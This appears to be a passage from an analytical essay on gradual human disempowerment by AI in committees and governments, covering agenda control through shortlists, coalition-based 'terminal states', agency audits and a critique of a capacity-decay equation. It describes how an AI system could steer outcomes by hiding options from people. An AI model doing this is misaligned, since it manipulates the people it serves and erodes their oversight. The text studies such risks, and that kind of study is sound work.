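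AI can also gain influence without a vote. Suppose five human members choose between options A, B and C. Two of them rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If an AI system draws up a shortlist of two, it can make any of the three options win by choosing the right pair. All ten possible three-member majorities still consist entirely of people. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes it as the most subtle way for people to lose influence, because they never learn about the options the AI system left out.

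Moon and Boudreaux define a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This resembles a classic result about voting, described in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters* (2023). Kirman and Sondermann studied rules that always rank the options consistently, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how the members rank those two. If a finite group uses such a rule for three or more options, one member alone is decisive, which makes that member a dictator. Majority voting avoids this because its rankings aren't always consistent, as the shortlist example shows.

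Suppose all the AI members of the committee are copies of one system and always vote together. From the third replacement on, that system decides everything, so the committee has reached the terminal state. But if five different AI systems hold the seats and vote independently, there are still ten minimal coalitions. Taken literally, the definition covers a committee run by a human dictator but not this one, in which no person has a vote. An analyst therefore has to look at who belongs to the coalitions as well as how close the committee is to the terminal state.

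These measures describe drift but don't explain why it happens. The example takes the number of AI members as given. Before the third replacement, three people still hold a majority and could refuse it, as the patient group does in a slippery-slope game. They might accept it because they don't see its significance, because they disagree with one another, or because someone outside the committee appoints its members. Each of these causes needs a different remedy, although the coalition counts are the same in all three cases.

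Boudreaux expects the terminal state to last because the AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer know how to use it, and removing the systems would be expensive. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He suggests watching signs such as how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. As with reviews of coding agents, an audit would need planted errors to interpret a falling override rate.

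### Equations for losing the capacity to object

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, supplies the law of motion that the coalition model lacks. He argues that AI systems will draw attention to dramatic crises, so governments will neglect prevention, hand more decisions to AI and lose the expertise to question it. The values that people built into the systems will then become hard to change. Let C be an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations and D its delegation level. Capacity follows

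next C = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U),

where U is 1 in years when the institution doesn't use its capacity and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates half its decisions but keeps using its capacity loses 4% of it a year and half of it in about 17 years. One that delegates everything and stops using its capacity loses half in less than four years.

Sahoo concludes that institutions that start with high capacity can keep delegation in check, while those that start with low capacity lose all of it. The equation doesn't support this, because the number in brackets is never above 1, so capacity can never grow. As long as an institution keeps delegating a fixed share of its decisions, however small, its capacity shrinks towards zero, and a high starting capacity only delays the decline.

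A recovery term could produce the two outcomes. Suppose practice adds 0.05 × (1 − C) × (1 − D) to capacity each year, where C is capacity and D is the share of decisions delegated, and the institution keeps using the capacity it has. Suppose it also delegates 20% of its decisions when C is above 0.5 and 90% when C is below 0.5. Its capacity then settles at 0.71 if it starts above 0.5 and at about 0.06 if it starts below.

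The missing recovery term also affects Sahoo's policy conclusions. He reports that ordinary safeguards, such as formal ways to challenge AI decisions, delay irreversible loss from about 18 years to 25 but don't prevent it. Without recovery in the equation, any measure that leaves some delegation in place can only slow the decline. Sahoo reached the same endpoint with slower and faster rates of loss, but he didn't vary the form of the equation, which largely determines that endpoint. He also reports that a full package of reforms would let capacity recover, but this equation has no term that would allow it.

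The other mechanisms are less developed mathematically. Sahoo makes delegation depend on attention and capacity, but he sets attention outside the model, so a loss of capacity can't affect attention. He gives no equation for values, although one of his graphs shows them diverging from what people want. He calls the outcome a rational equilibrium, but the model has no players or payoffs. Zero capacity with complete delegation is a rest point of the model.

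The evidence for the rates of loss is weak. Sahoo says complex skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice, but he cites a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. A loss of 10% a month would also compound to 72% a year, eight times the 9% in his equation. The studies he cites on privatisation are more relevant. In one, a prison service lost about 8% of its internal capability each year after it handed work to contractors.

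Sahoo also reports that American federal spending on prevention fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024 and never regained its level from before the financial crisis. This fits his view that prevention doesn't recover after a crisis, but Congress can cut a budget for many reasons, and spending is only a rough guide to expertise. Governments also couldn't delegate much to AI for most of that period, so the figures can't show the effects of delegation.

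Agencies that took work back from contractors would be a better test of the equation's form. Researchers could measure how well agency staff caught errors before the agency outsourced the work, while contractors did it, and for several years after it returned. If the staff regained their ability, the equation would need a recovery term, and the speed of recovery would indicate how much delegation an agency could reverse. If they didn't, even with adequate budgets and new recruits, Sahoo's pessimism would be better supported.
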